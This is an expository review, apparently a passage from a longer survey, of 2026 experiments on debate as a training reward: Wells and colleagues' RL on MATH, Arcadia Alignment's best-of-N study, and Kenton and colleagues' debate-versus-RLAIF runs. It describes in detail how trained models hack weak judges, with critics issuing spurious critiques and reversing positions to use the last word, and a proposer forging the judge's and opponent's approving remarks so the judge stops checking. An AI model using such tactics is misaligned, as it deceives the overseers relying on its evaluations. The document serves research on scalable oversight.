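In summer 2026, two small teams extended the test-time experiments of Elasky and colleagues. They used a judge's verdict as a reward and measured whether the proposer's answers improved. Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026) ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and had the critic speak last. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, selected among many samples instead of training, and had the proposer speak last. The two studies are not fully independent, because Pfau helped supervise both.

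### Reinforcement learning with a critic that speaks last

Wells and colleagues trained two versions of debate. In the two-turn version (AB), the proposer speaks and the critic responds. In the four-turn version (ABAB), the proposer then replies to the critique and the critic speaks again.

They compared both versions with two baselines that have no critic. The first, which they call consultancy, is close to plain RLAIF because the judge rewards the proposer without seeing a critique. The second is RLVR. They expected consultancy to perform worst and RLVR to perform best.

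Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. The judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in the first set of runs and the same Qwen model in the second. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.

Each training step consisted of 512 debates, eight on each of 64 problems. A step cost about $2.50, so a run of 100 steps cost about $250. The training program computed advantages separately for proposers and critics, comparing each debater's reward with the mean for the eight debaters in the same role on the same problem.

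This grouping makes the critic's training signal noisy. The eight critics in a group attacked eight different solutions, so a critic could score above average just because it was assigned an incorrect solution. Kenton and colleagues avoided this by sampling several critiques of the same solution.

### Better answers, worse verdicts

Proposer accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, the runs finished in the expected order, with both debates between consultancy and RLVR. With the Qwen judge, the runs were too close to rank. That judge could tell correct from wrong solutions almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

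In the four-turn debates, judge accuracy fell instead. The Llama judge's accuracy dropped steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's accuracy also fell, but more slowly and by less. The proposer's accuracy still kept rising.

Wells and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. Typically, it called the solution incomplete and said that "it fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". The researchers call these attacks spurious critiques.

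In the four-turn version, the critic also learned to reverse its position. In its first speech, it told the judge that the proposal appeared correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut. In its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply, the critic declared the same proposal incorrect, and the weak judge usually accepted this.

The complaint about incomplete proofs may have worked partly because the task was ambiguous. A solution to a MATH problem counted as correct if its final answer was right, but the judge ruled on whether the solution was valid, and a terse solution can reach the right answer without being a proof. Wells and colleagues suspect that giving the judge different verdicts to choose from might reduce the problem. But a stricter standard can't explain why a critic would endorse a solution and then condemn it without new evidence.

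### Last-mover advantage

Last-mover advantage is the benefit a player gets from speaking when the opponent can no longer reply. If the last speech contains a false claim, the judge has to find the error alone. In Irving and colleagues' 2018 pixel experiment, moving last was a much bigger advantage when the liar could change its claim during the game. Wells and colleagues' critic could also change its position after its first speech. Elasky and colleagues' critics had to declare a position before the speeches began and could not change it.

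Wells and colleagues attribute the spurious critiques to the critic being rewarded for getting the proposal rejected, with no separate incentive to be honest, and to its having the last word. They blame the rules rather than a particular model, and expect similar behaviour with other debaters and other tasks. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters on a larger scale that August, also think judge hacking is probably the default unless the developer restricts the players.

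The critic also speaks last in AB, but Wells and colleagues single out the four-turn runs for the fall in judge accuracy, so having the last word cannot fully explain it. The longer format gave the critic a second speech, which let it hold back its attack until after the rebuttal. An extra round can therefore make a debate less fair to the proposer, even though it gives the proposer a chance to reply.

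They suggest penalising the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both players write their final statements at the same time. The penalty would need a reliable way to recognise a spurious critique, which the weak judge lacked. Simultaneous statements would stop either player from having the last word, but a critic could still save its real attack for the final statement, and the proposer would have to guess what it would be. Wells and colleagues have not established whether such repairs would make the game robust or whether subtler failures would replace the old ones.

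### How a proposer can improve while losing

A proposer can get better even when the judge rejects most of its correct answers, because only differences in reward within a group of attempts affect training. A reward of 0.1 is a good result if the other attempts earned 0.05.

Suppose four of the eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the judge gives a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The figures below are invented.

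| Stage | Correct attempts approved | Wrong attempts approved | Mean reward | Average advantage of a correct attempt | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to mislead | 90% | 60% | 0.75 | +0.15 | 65% |
| After the critic learns to mislead | 15% | 5% | 0.10 | +0.05 | 55% |

The advantage here is the reward minus the group's mean, as in Wells and colleagues' runs. In the second row, the proposer loses nine debates in ten, and the judge is only slightly better than chance. But correct attempts still do better than wrong ones on average, so each update pushes the proposer towards correct answers.

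However, the push is weaker, with the average advantage shrinking to a third. The judge also now rejects all eight attempts in about 43% of groups (0.85⁴ × 0.95⁴), and those groups provide no signal. In the first row, all eight verdicts agree in only about 9% of groups. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected correct and wrong answers equally often, the proposer would stop learning from the verdicts.

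Wells and colleagues suggest that a developer who only wants good proposals might accept a protocol in which the judge gets worse. This is risky without an answer key, because in the example a developer could not tell from the rewards alone whether the judge still slightly favours correct answers or has started to favour wrong ones. The developer would need to check the judge regularly on a sample of problems with known answers, which Wells and colleagues also mention as an option.

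### One seed and an easy dataset

The comparison between debate and consultancy is weak evidence because each curve comes from a single random seed. Wells and colleagues say their other experiments agreed with it, but they have not run a larger analysis. They also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, adjusting the debate prompts before training until the proposer's reward correlated well with its accuracy. Part of debate's lead may therefore come from better prompts.

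They did not test the parts of the method separately either. The debaters' prompts included a note about seeking the truth in every run. No run kept the critic frozen while the proposer learned, so the results can't show whether training the critic helps.

MATH is also an easy test by 2026 standards. Developers have been improving their models on it for years, and the near-perfect Qwen judge shows that little of it was still hard for a model of this size. Some of the improvement in every run may have had nothing to do with the judge, because a model can raise its score by learning to finish within the token limit. The cost estimate assumes a limit of 768 tokens for each piece of writing, which is short for a hard competition problem.

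The evidence for judge hacking is stronger than the evidence for better answers, because judge hacking appeared with both judges, the transcripts show how it works, and the debate rules give the critic an obvious incentive to do it.

### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

To compare protocols on stronger models without training them, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N, which samples several outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model's weights stay the same, but the selected outputs resemble those of a model trained slightly to score well with the judge.

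The idea relies on the over-optimisation curves that Gao and colleagues measured for both methods. For best-of-N, they fitted the true score with

R(d) = d(α − βd)

As before, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This curve is a parabola. The true score peaks at d = α / 2β and is back where it started at d = α / β. With best-of-N, the divergence doesn't have to be estimated, because it depends only on the number of samples n:

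KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Samples, n | KL | d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. The Arcadia experiments stop at 20, which is weak optimisation by comparison. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the true score would peak at d = 2, or about 148 samples. A judge whose guidance already does harm at 10 or 20 samples is therefore very easy to exploit.

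Optimisation pressure grows slowly as more samples are drawn. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a policy with divergence K can improve the true reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. That limit is about 2.0 standard deviations for best-of-20, and doubling it would take nearly 10,000 samples. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law fitted both best-of-N and a method that reweights the whole policy, which gives some support to treating selection as a simple form of reward optimisation.

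Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N for the same effect, so the two can't be compared at equal values of d. Gao and colleagues found a closer match between the two methods when they plotted the true score against the score being optimised. The Arcadia researchers therefore expect the slope of proposer accuracy against win rate (the judge's average score for the proposer) to carry over to real training better than the accuracy itself.

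This expectation goes beyond the evidence in one respect. Gao and colleagues studied a single player facing a trained reward model, whereas a debate has two players trying to influence the judge. They also warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could actively manipulate the reward. The Arcadia researchers call a good result with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

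### Picking the answer that survives its critics

To avoid drawing new samples for every setting, the researchers generated one large pool of answers per question and calculated how often best-of-n would choose each of them. If the pool holds N answers and the answers are ranked by score, with rank 1 the lowest and rank N the highest, then best-of-n picks the answer of rank r with probability

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

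The first term is the probability that none of the n draws beats this answer. The second is the probability that all n draws are worse, which means this answer was never drawn. With a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. Proposer accuracy is the sum of the selection probabilities of all the correct answers in the pool.

In a debate, an answer's score depends on the critique, so the procedure starts from the last speech and works backwards:

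1. The debater model writes 50 answers to a question and 50 critiques of each answer. The judge scores every pair of answer and critique.
2. For each answer, the critic applies best-of-m with the ranking reversed, which favours the critiques that leave the answer with the lowest scores.
3. The answer's value is the average judge score under this selection.
4. The proposer applies best-of-n to the answers, ranked by these values.

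When the debate includes a rebuttal, the model also writes 20 replies to each critique. The proposer first selects among the replies, the critic then selects among the critiques, taking into account the replies they would receive, and the proposer finally selects an answer.

A small invented example shows what each speech can change. The task is to write a program that returns the largest number in a list. One program is wrong because it starts its running maximum at 0, so it returns 0 for the list (−4, −2). The other correctly starts from the first number. The wrong program has neater comments, and a judge who sees only the programs scores it 0.90 and the correct one 0.70. Optimising against the judge alone therefore selects the wrong program.

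| Program | Critique | Judge's score after critique | Judge's score after best rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | May be slow on long lists | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Wrong | Returns 0 for (−4, −2) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Correct | May be slow on long lists | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Correct | Has no comments | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Correct | Returns 5 for (5, 2, 7), which is false | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Suppose first that the critic does not generate the false claim in the last row. It picks the most damaging critique of each program, which leaves the wrong program with 0.20 and the correct one with 0.45. The proposer now selects the correct program instead of the wrong one.

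If the critic draws more samples and finds the false claim, the correct program's value drops to 0.10 and the wrong program wins again, so a stronger critic has made the result worse. The proposer can fix this with a rebuttal that traces the correct program on (5, 2, 7) and shows that it replaces 5 with 7, which raises the score to 0.80. No reply can do much against the true counterexample. After the best replies, the most damaging critique leaves the wrong program with 0.25 and the correct one with 0.60, so the proposer selects the correct program.

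### Results on 28 questions

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters, with its reasoning switched off to save money. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof). The researchers picked questions that Sonnet answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

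The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, replied "yes" or "no" in a single token, without reasoning. Each answer's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This gave a continuous score from one call, whereas repeated yes-or-no verdicts would have left many answers tied.

Even so, a full set of answers, critiques and rebuttals takes about 52,500 model calls and costs about $500 per question. That is twice the cost of a 100-step training run in Wells and colleagues' study, but that study used a much weaker model.

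| Task | Proposer optimised against the judge alone | Effect of adding a critique | Effect of adding a rebuttal | Debate compared with extra thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell | Reversed the fall | Further gain | Debate better |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Further gain | Further gain | Debate better |
| Lean proofs | Judge hacking | Reduced it | Accuracy fell | Extra thinking better |

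On LiveCodeBench, optimising against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critique lowered the win rate and raised accuracy. With both a critique and a rebuttal, accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1 came close to the maximum.

A debate also adds a lot of text from a capable model, which could help for reasons unrelated to argument. To test this, the researchers let Sonnet think before answering, with a token budget equal to the length of the longest debate. Accuracy rose on all three tasks, but debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, so the extra tokens alone do not explain its gains there. On Lean, thinking raised accuracy more than debate did, probably because writing a proof takes a long chain of reasoning that the proposer could not do with reasoning switched off.

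The rebuttal also backfired on Lean, where it raised the proposer's win rate while lowering its accuracy. The proposer had the last word, and its prompt told it to defend the proof and never concede. A judge that has to answer in a single token cannot run the proof, so it can easily accept a confident but false account of what a command does. In Wells and colleagues' runs, having the last word instead helped the critic defeat correct answers.

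These patterns held on average over three judges. They also held for 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet got right only some of the time. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers let the Qwen judge reason and used the average of eight verdicts as its score. The only large change was higher accuracy when the proposer faced the judge alone. Sonnet's critiques evidently helped this weaker judge more than its own reasoning did.

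The gains from rebuttals seem to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' test-time finding that further speeches barely changed the verdict. The critics' instructions probably explain much of the difference. Under the Arcadia prompt, the critic could not concede, so it objected to every correct answer and the proposer had many more false claims to correct.

### No measurable gain from a stronger critic

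The researchers tested whether the critic needs to improve along with the proposer by comparing an ordinary critic, prompted but not optimised, with one that picked the best of ten critiques. Proposer accuracy was about the same with either critic on all three tasks. Optimising the rebuttal made no clear difference either.

On LiveCodeBench, a stronger critic had a noisy or negative effect without a rebuttal. With a rebuttal, the effect looked slightly positive when the proposer was also strongly optimised. This fits the invented example above, but the confidence intervals were too wide to distinguish the effect from zero.

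The method has trouble detecting gains this small. Under best-of-10, the ten most damaging of the 50 critiques carry 89% of the weight, so the estimate depends on only a few critiques per answer. The questions may also have been too easy. If an ordinary critic already brings the proposer close to the maximum, a better critic can add little. The researchers think a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to get past the ordinary one, and their experiments did not reach that point.

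Results also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten LiveCodeBench problems, usually by finding a numerical counterexample. It did harm on one problem, because even the best critiques didn't contain an input that broke the program.

One of the published successes shows how fragile this process is. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which matched the one example it had. For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also gave 6 as the true value but called the match accidental, and the program scored 0.59. A strong critique gave the true value as 4 and rejected the formula, and the score fell to 0.

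The true value is 5. The walk takes one step to the first endpoint and one step back, then three more on average to reach the other endpoint, since each time it leaves the centre it has an even chance of returning to the endpoint it has already visited. The winning critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong value. The judge seems to have rewarded it for sounding definite, and an equally definite miscalculation could lead the judge to reject a correct program. A proposer allowed to reply could at least point out the mistake.

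A follow-up analysis in the comments below the Arcadia Alignment note suggests that much of the benefit comes from averaging. Even without optimisation, the procedure scores each answer by its average over many critiques, which removes a lot of noise from the judge's opinion. When the follow-up separated averaging from picking the most damaging critique, averaging had a large effect and picking the most damaging critique had very little, except on LiveCodeBench with a rebuttal.

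In Wells and colleagues' runs, each solution met one critic, so its reward depended on how a single exchange happened to go. A frozen critic may work much less well in training than in the Arcadia experiments unless the developer also generates many critiques of each answer.

### What selection cannot imitate

Best-of-N treats each question separately, whereas in reinforcement learning a trick that fools the judge on one problem can spread to all the others. The Arcadia Alignment researchers acknowledge that their method cannot capture such universal tricks.

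*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on its own verdicts, without a critic, and then tested it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. Of the 255 answers that three families of judges newly accepted after the first round of training, 117 had previously convinced none of them. Training had led the model towards a kind of error that the judges all tended to miss and that it had rarely made before.

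The Arcadia critics had reasoning switched off, so they had to look for errors while writing their speeches. They often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. Critics that can think privately first might gain more from optimisation. The researchers also did not test how much the results depend on the wording of the prompts.

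### The last word and the ranking of answers

The two studies let different players speak last, so their results cannot be combined into a single estimate of the value of more rounds.

| | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Longest debate | ABAB | ABA |
| Last speaker | Critic | Proposer |
| Optimisation | Reinforcement learning of both players | Best of up to 20 answers, 10 critiques |
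| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Qwen3.6-35B, one token |
| Main failure in the longest debate | Judge rejects correct answers | Proposer accuracy falls on Lean |

When the critic speaks last, it tends to lower the scores of all answers. The proposer can still learn as long as correct answers lose fewer points than wrong ones, which apparently happened on MATH. When the proposer speaks last, it can correct false objections, but it can also persuade the judge to accept a wrong answer. In either case, the harm depends on whether the final speech changes which answers score highest.

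On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, a correct proposer could often answer the critic with concrete evidence, such as a trace of the program or the cells of a grid. The judge could follow such a reply, and a proposer defending a wrong answer had no equally good one. It is much harder to tell from a short argument whether a Lean command closes a goal, so correct and incorrect proofs can receive equally convincing defences. A rebuttal's value may therefore depend less on the number of rounds than on whether the judge can check the final speech.

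## August 2026: Debate against ordinary AI feedback in reinforcement learning

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger comparison of debate with plain RLAIF. The small runs earlier that summer had used problems the starting model could mostly solve already. Kenton and colleagues chose harder ones, so that the proposer still had to learn mathematics and the critic still had to learn to find mistakes.

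### The problems, the policy and the judge

The problems came from a private dataset that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Kenton and colleagues randomly assigned half the problems to training and the other half to validation. The accuracy figures below are for the validation half.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class after supervised fine-tuning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model, and it stayed frozen. Working alone, the judge solved 65.6% of the training problems and 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so for most of each run a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

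The baseline already had some protection against hacking. Its judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that cited an advanced result without proving it, since the proposer might have made the result up.

In AB, each solution received only one critique. The judge voted eight times on each transcript, which reduced the randomness from the judge but not from the critic. Debate therefore lacked the averaging over many critiques that seems to have produced much of its benefit in the best-of-N experiments.

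### Reward, judge and accuracy during training

| Measure | Plain RLAIF (A) | Debate (AB) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | Keeps rising | Rises less |
| Judge's MCC | Falls steadily | Stays stable for much longer |
| Proposer accuracy | Rises, peaks early, then falls | Rises more slowly to a higher peak and stays near it |

The RLAIF runs show standard over-optimisation. Wrong answers were becoming more common late in these runs, so the fall in MCC at that stage can't be explained by wrong answers becoming rarer.

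A stable reward in the debate runs could be misleading, because the proposer's win rate stays flat if the proposer and the critic improve at the same speed. Kenton and colleagues therefore made proposers play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic kept improving against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently. Validation accuracy also levelled off about 40% of the way through.

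The same test showed no clear sign of cycling, a problem Irving and colleagues had warned of, in which players forget old skills and then have to relearn them. But the test only compared checkpoints separated by at most about 5% of the training run, so it could have missed slower cycles.

### Where the 45% comes from

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
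| Plain RLAIF (A) | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate (AB) | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the performance gap. This is debate's advantage over RLAIF divided by RLVR's advantage over RLAIF:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

On 1,000 problems, the debate-trained proposer would solve about 21 more than the RLAIF-trained one and about 26 fewer than the one trained on true answers. The percentage sounds large because the gap between RLAIF and training on true answers is small. RLAIF had already raised accuracy by at least 6 percentage points, about three times what debate added.

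Kenton and colleagues do not know why the peak was higher, but they suspect that a judge that stays reliable lets the proposer spend longer learning mathematics rather than persuasion. They also do not know why accuracy under debate levelled off instead of continuing towards the RLVR level.

They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak. They found the step at which each run performed best, pooled the answers from around those steps for each method, and treated every answer as independent. They then drew 100,000 pairs of plausible accuracies, one for each method, and calculated the share of pairs in which debate was ahead.

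The answers are not independent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. The proposer answers some problems several times, and it tends to get easy ones right every time and hard ones wrong every time, so eight attempts at one problem provide less information than one attempt at each of eight problems. In an invented example, if each problem had four attempts with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance of each accuracy would be 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as in the calculation, and the probability would fall from 99.87% to about 97%. Using the same problems for both methods would cancel some of the error, but the example shows how sensitive the result is to correlation between answers.

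Pooling also hides differences between runs. Two RLAIF runs with different random seeds can reach different accuracies, and more answers from the same run do not reduce that uncertainty. With three RLAIF runs and four debate runs, even the strongest possible result, with every debate run beating every RLAIF run, would happen by chance one time in 35. Kenton and colleagues say that the debate runs had similar peaks and varied about as much as the RLAIF runs, but do not list the peaks.

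Each of the four debate runs used a different set-up. Three limited the critic to 50, 100 and 150 words respectively, and the fourth gave the critic a different prompt. This makes the gain less likely to depend on one lucky setting, but because no set-up was repeated, there is no estimate of how much the result varies by chance.

The 45% is even less certain, because it also depends on the single RLVR run. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the share recovered at about 15% to 75%, before allowing for correlated answers or differences between runs. Debate probably reaches a higher peak on these problems, but the experiment doesn't show whether it closes a fifth of the gap or most of it.

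### Why holding the peak matters more

The comparison of peaks favours RLAIF in one respect. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to find the best point in each run, whereas a developer without a key would see only that the reward was still rising. RLAIF could therefore achieve the 72.63% if someone stopped training at exactly the right time.

A developer could pay experts to mark a sample of answers at intervals, but this would detect a collapse in accuracy much more easily than a peak. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 74% to 64% requires about 330 marked answers at each checkpoint, while a fall from 74% to 72% requires about 7,700. The choice of when to stop training matters much less under debate, because accuracy stays near its peak for many steps. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important in practice than the 2-point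 difference in peak accuracy.

This is also the result most vulnerable to a flaw in the comparison. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, to a quarter of the RLAIF rate for debate. Also, only about half of each debate batch trained the proposer's solutions. After the same number of steps, the debate proposer had therefore probably moved much less from its starting point than the RLAIF model had.

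In Gao and colleagues' curves, over-optimisation depends on that distance, not on the number of steps. If plain RLAIF at a quarter of the learning rate followed the same path more slowly, its accuracy would also take longer to decline. Kenton and colleagues report no RLAIF run at the lower rate, so slower training may partly explain why debate's accuracy lasts longer.

Slower training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If the debate proposer were only learning more slowly, it should eventually have reached the same peak as the RLAIF proposer, but it went higher. A lower learning rate can sometimes raise a peak by itself, though. The debate players also seem to have stopped improving at around 40% of the run, and accuracy didn't then collapse as it did under RLAIF. The two proposers also picked up different habits. A difference in speed would not produce this unless the debate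 runs ended too early for the worst habits to appear.

Running RLAIF at the lower rate for at least four times as many steps would largely settle the question, as would plotting both methods' accuracy against distance from the starting policy.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

Under plain RLAIF, the proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions. It inserted comments that posed as the judge or as Bob, the opponent it had been prompted to expect. About 90% of its solutions contained these impersonations by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproven shortcuts and sometimes said that the problem itself was flawed.

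One published example, from the second half of training, is a problem about a secretary's pile of letters. During the day, the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile in that order, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters that remain.

The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first after lunch. Each of the first seven letters is then either still in the pile or already typed, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, after some of the others have been typed. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, because letter 9 can be absent or take any of k + 1 places. Adding these up over all possible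 piles gives 448 + 256 = 704.

After reaching 128, the proposer wrote a review in Bob's name finding no flaws, attributed several approving remarks to the judge, and commented on what it needed to do to earn its reward. The judge accepted the answer, evidently without working through the problem. Its explanation followed the proposer's steps almost line by line and added a new mistake by putting letter 9 last in the afternoon, where the proposer had put it first.

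This became typical over the course of RLAIF training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to about 500, and it increasingly repeated the proposer's steps and accepted its assumptions. The judge's weights never changed, so the whole decline came from the proposer, which had learned to write solutions in a way that made the judge stop checking them.

A simple filter could catch solutions written in the judge's name, but Kenton and colleagues do not report trying one. It would block only that trick, and the proposer could still find others. In the accompanying blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single policy trained directly on the judge's rewards learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried. They suspect that strong optimisation will find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent that source is. Their experiments support this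 for one weak judge and one type of problem, but they did not test a judge as strong as the policy.

### What changed with a critic

The debate-trained proposer did not develop the same hacking habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The judge kept checking solutions step by step. The critic was meant to have this effect, and some transcripts show how it did.

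In one problem, the proposer had to minimise the product of two quantities, E and F, that add up to 8. E is the sum of three positive ratios that multiply to 1. The proposer showed that E is at least about 3.62, took that as its minimum and got a product of about 15.86. In fewer than 100 words, the critic objected that E can't equal 3.62, because the equation for the three ratios would then have only one real solution.

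The judge could check this with a short argument. At the proposer's value, the three ratios would have to be equal. Since they multiply to 1, each would be 1, and E would be 3 instead of 3.62. The judge rejected the answer. The correct minimum is 22√11 − 57, or about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was wrong by less than 1% and would have been easy to accept.

The critic's objections were not always this good. It learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether the numbers had to be real. Quibbles sometimes won one or two votes out of eight but rarely a majority. In another published transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution was inconsistent about a term equal to zero, but the judge worked through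 the algebra and upheld the solution.

Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The default prompt instructed it to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions, but it received reward only for votes against the proposer. A critic with a more combative prompt ended up behaving the same way, so the wording of the instructions made no lasting difference under this reward.

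These descriptions come from a partly automated reading of the transcripts, and Kenton and colleagues chose the examples. They say they do not fully understand which hacking behaviours debate prevents. The critic may have penalised impersonation directly by exposing it. It may also have made such tricks useless by giving the judge a specific step to check.

### Tricks spread more easily than mathematics

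Kenton and colleagues also compared rewards on the training problems with rewards on the held-out ones. Under RLVR, the policy earned much higher rewards on the training problems. The gap was much smaller when a judge supplied the reward, with or without a critic.

They then repeated the RLAIF and RLVR runs with only a fifth of the training problems. Both kinds of training sped up. Under RLVR, accuracy rose faster on the training problems but ended up lower on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. Under RLAIF, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones widened only a little, so what the policy had learned about getting high scores from the judge still worked on new problems.

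The likely reason is that a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A fake verdict in the judge's name can fool it on a question about letters or ratios, but knowing how to count piles of letters does not help with ratios. Kenton and colleagues offer this only as an intuition and are still investigating the gap. Some of the reward under RLAIF also comes from correct solutions, so the measurement does not show only how much the model exploits the judge's mistakes.

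If they are right, two common safeguards are weaker than they look. Developers usually check for overfitting by testing whether a model's reward holds up on new questions, but a general trick passes that test because it fools the judge on those too. Cleaning up most of the training data may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues point out that even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy a habit it then uses everywhere.

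### Remedies that did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to a problem and having it choose the better one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make the flaws in a wrong one more obvious. Instead, the policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked the ordinary one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

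If 70% of solutions are correct and the two in a pair are independent, both are right in 49% of pairs and both are wrong in 9%. So in 58% of pairs, neither final answer is better than the other, and the debate judge can only pick a winner by style or presentation. The share is higher in practice, because two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. An ordinary judge can approve or reject both solutions, so it doesn't have to reward style in this way.

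In a second alternative, the proposer had to write its solution as short numbered steps, to make it easier for the judge to check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than under plain RLAIF and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that following the format took up capacity that the model needed for mathematics. The proposer could still fool the judge despite the numbered steps.

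Two variants of debate also failed in preliminary experiments, giving results similar to plain RLAIF or worse. One allowed draws, and the other used a frozen model, accessed through an API, as the critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic together with the proposer is essential.

This contrasts with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, which showed no measurable gain from optimising the critic. The two results are compatible if a fixed critic works only under light optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning, a trick learned on one problem can spread to the rest, so a fixed critic becomes another fixed target to exploit. Not averaging over many critiques may also have mattered.

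However, the evidence against frozen critics is thin. Kenton and colleagues mention the result in a single sentence, without figures. Their frozen critic may have done badly because it was a weaker model than the policy, not because it wasn't trained. Using a frozen copy of the policy as the critic would separate the two explanations.

*RLAC* (2025) supports training the critic, though in a game with different rules. The critic names one fact or test case on which the other model's output will probably fail, and an outside checker determines whether it does. If the output fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the other model gets 0; if it passes, the rewards are reversed. In experiments on short biographies and computer programs, a critic that trained alongside its opponent worked better than a fixed one. But that critic could earn a reward only by finding a real error, because the checker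 could not be persuaded. When a weak model judges instead, training can also make the critic better at winning with false objections.

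## August 2026: The rebuttal turn with a weaker judge, and the limits placed on the critic

Kenton and colleagues also trained with ABA to test whether adding a rebuttal improves on AB. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, they found no advantage. They think this was because the judge was already robust under AB, which left little for a rebuttal to improve.

### A judge with fifty words and no reasoning

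Kenton and colleagues expected rebuttals to matter more to a judge that couldn't solve the problems itself and had to rely on the players. To create such a judge, they kept the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but turned off its reasoning and told it to reply in fewer than fifty words.

| Judge | Protocol | Judge's MCC during training | Proposer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | AB | Stable for a long time | High and steady |
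| Weakened | A | Least stable | Lowest |
| Weakened | AB | Much less stable than with the normal judge | In between |
| Weakened | ABA | Starts lower, but declines about as slowly as with the normal judge under AB | Nearly matches the normal judge under AB |

With the weakened judge, each extra speech helped on both measures. The rebuttal recovered most of what the proposer lost when the judge stopped reasoning. This is the most direct evidence so far that an extra round can improve training. It also shows why a test without training could miss the benefit. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals barely changed verdicts at test time, but they did not treat this as evidence against using them in training.

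A judge that can reason may still need rebuttals if it finds the problems or the critic's objections hard. In Arcadia Alignment's programming tests, letting the judge reason had hardly changed the pattern.

Training speed complicates this comparison too, because first solutions get only about a third of the training in ABA, compared with half in AB. Slower training alone could therefore produce the same ordering in judge MCC, but it would not so easily explain why accuracy was also highest under ABA or why the judge's explanations improved. Kenton and colleagues show these results as curves without listing the peak accuracies, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than their order.

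### Why a slow decline may matter more than a good start

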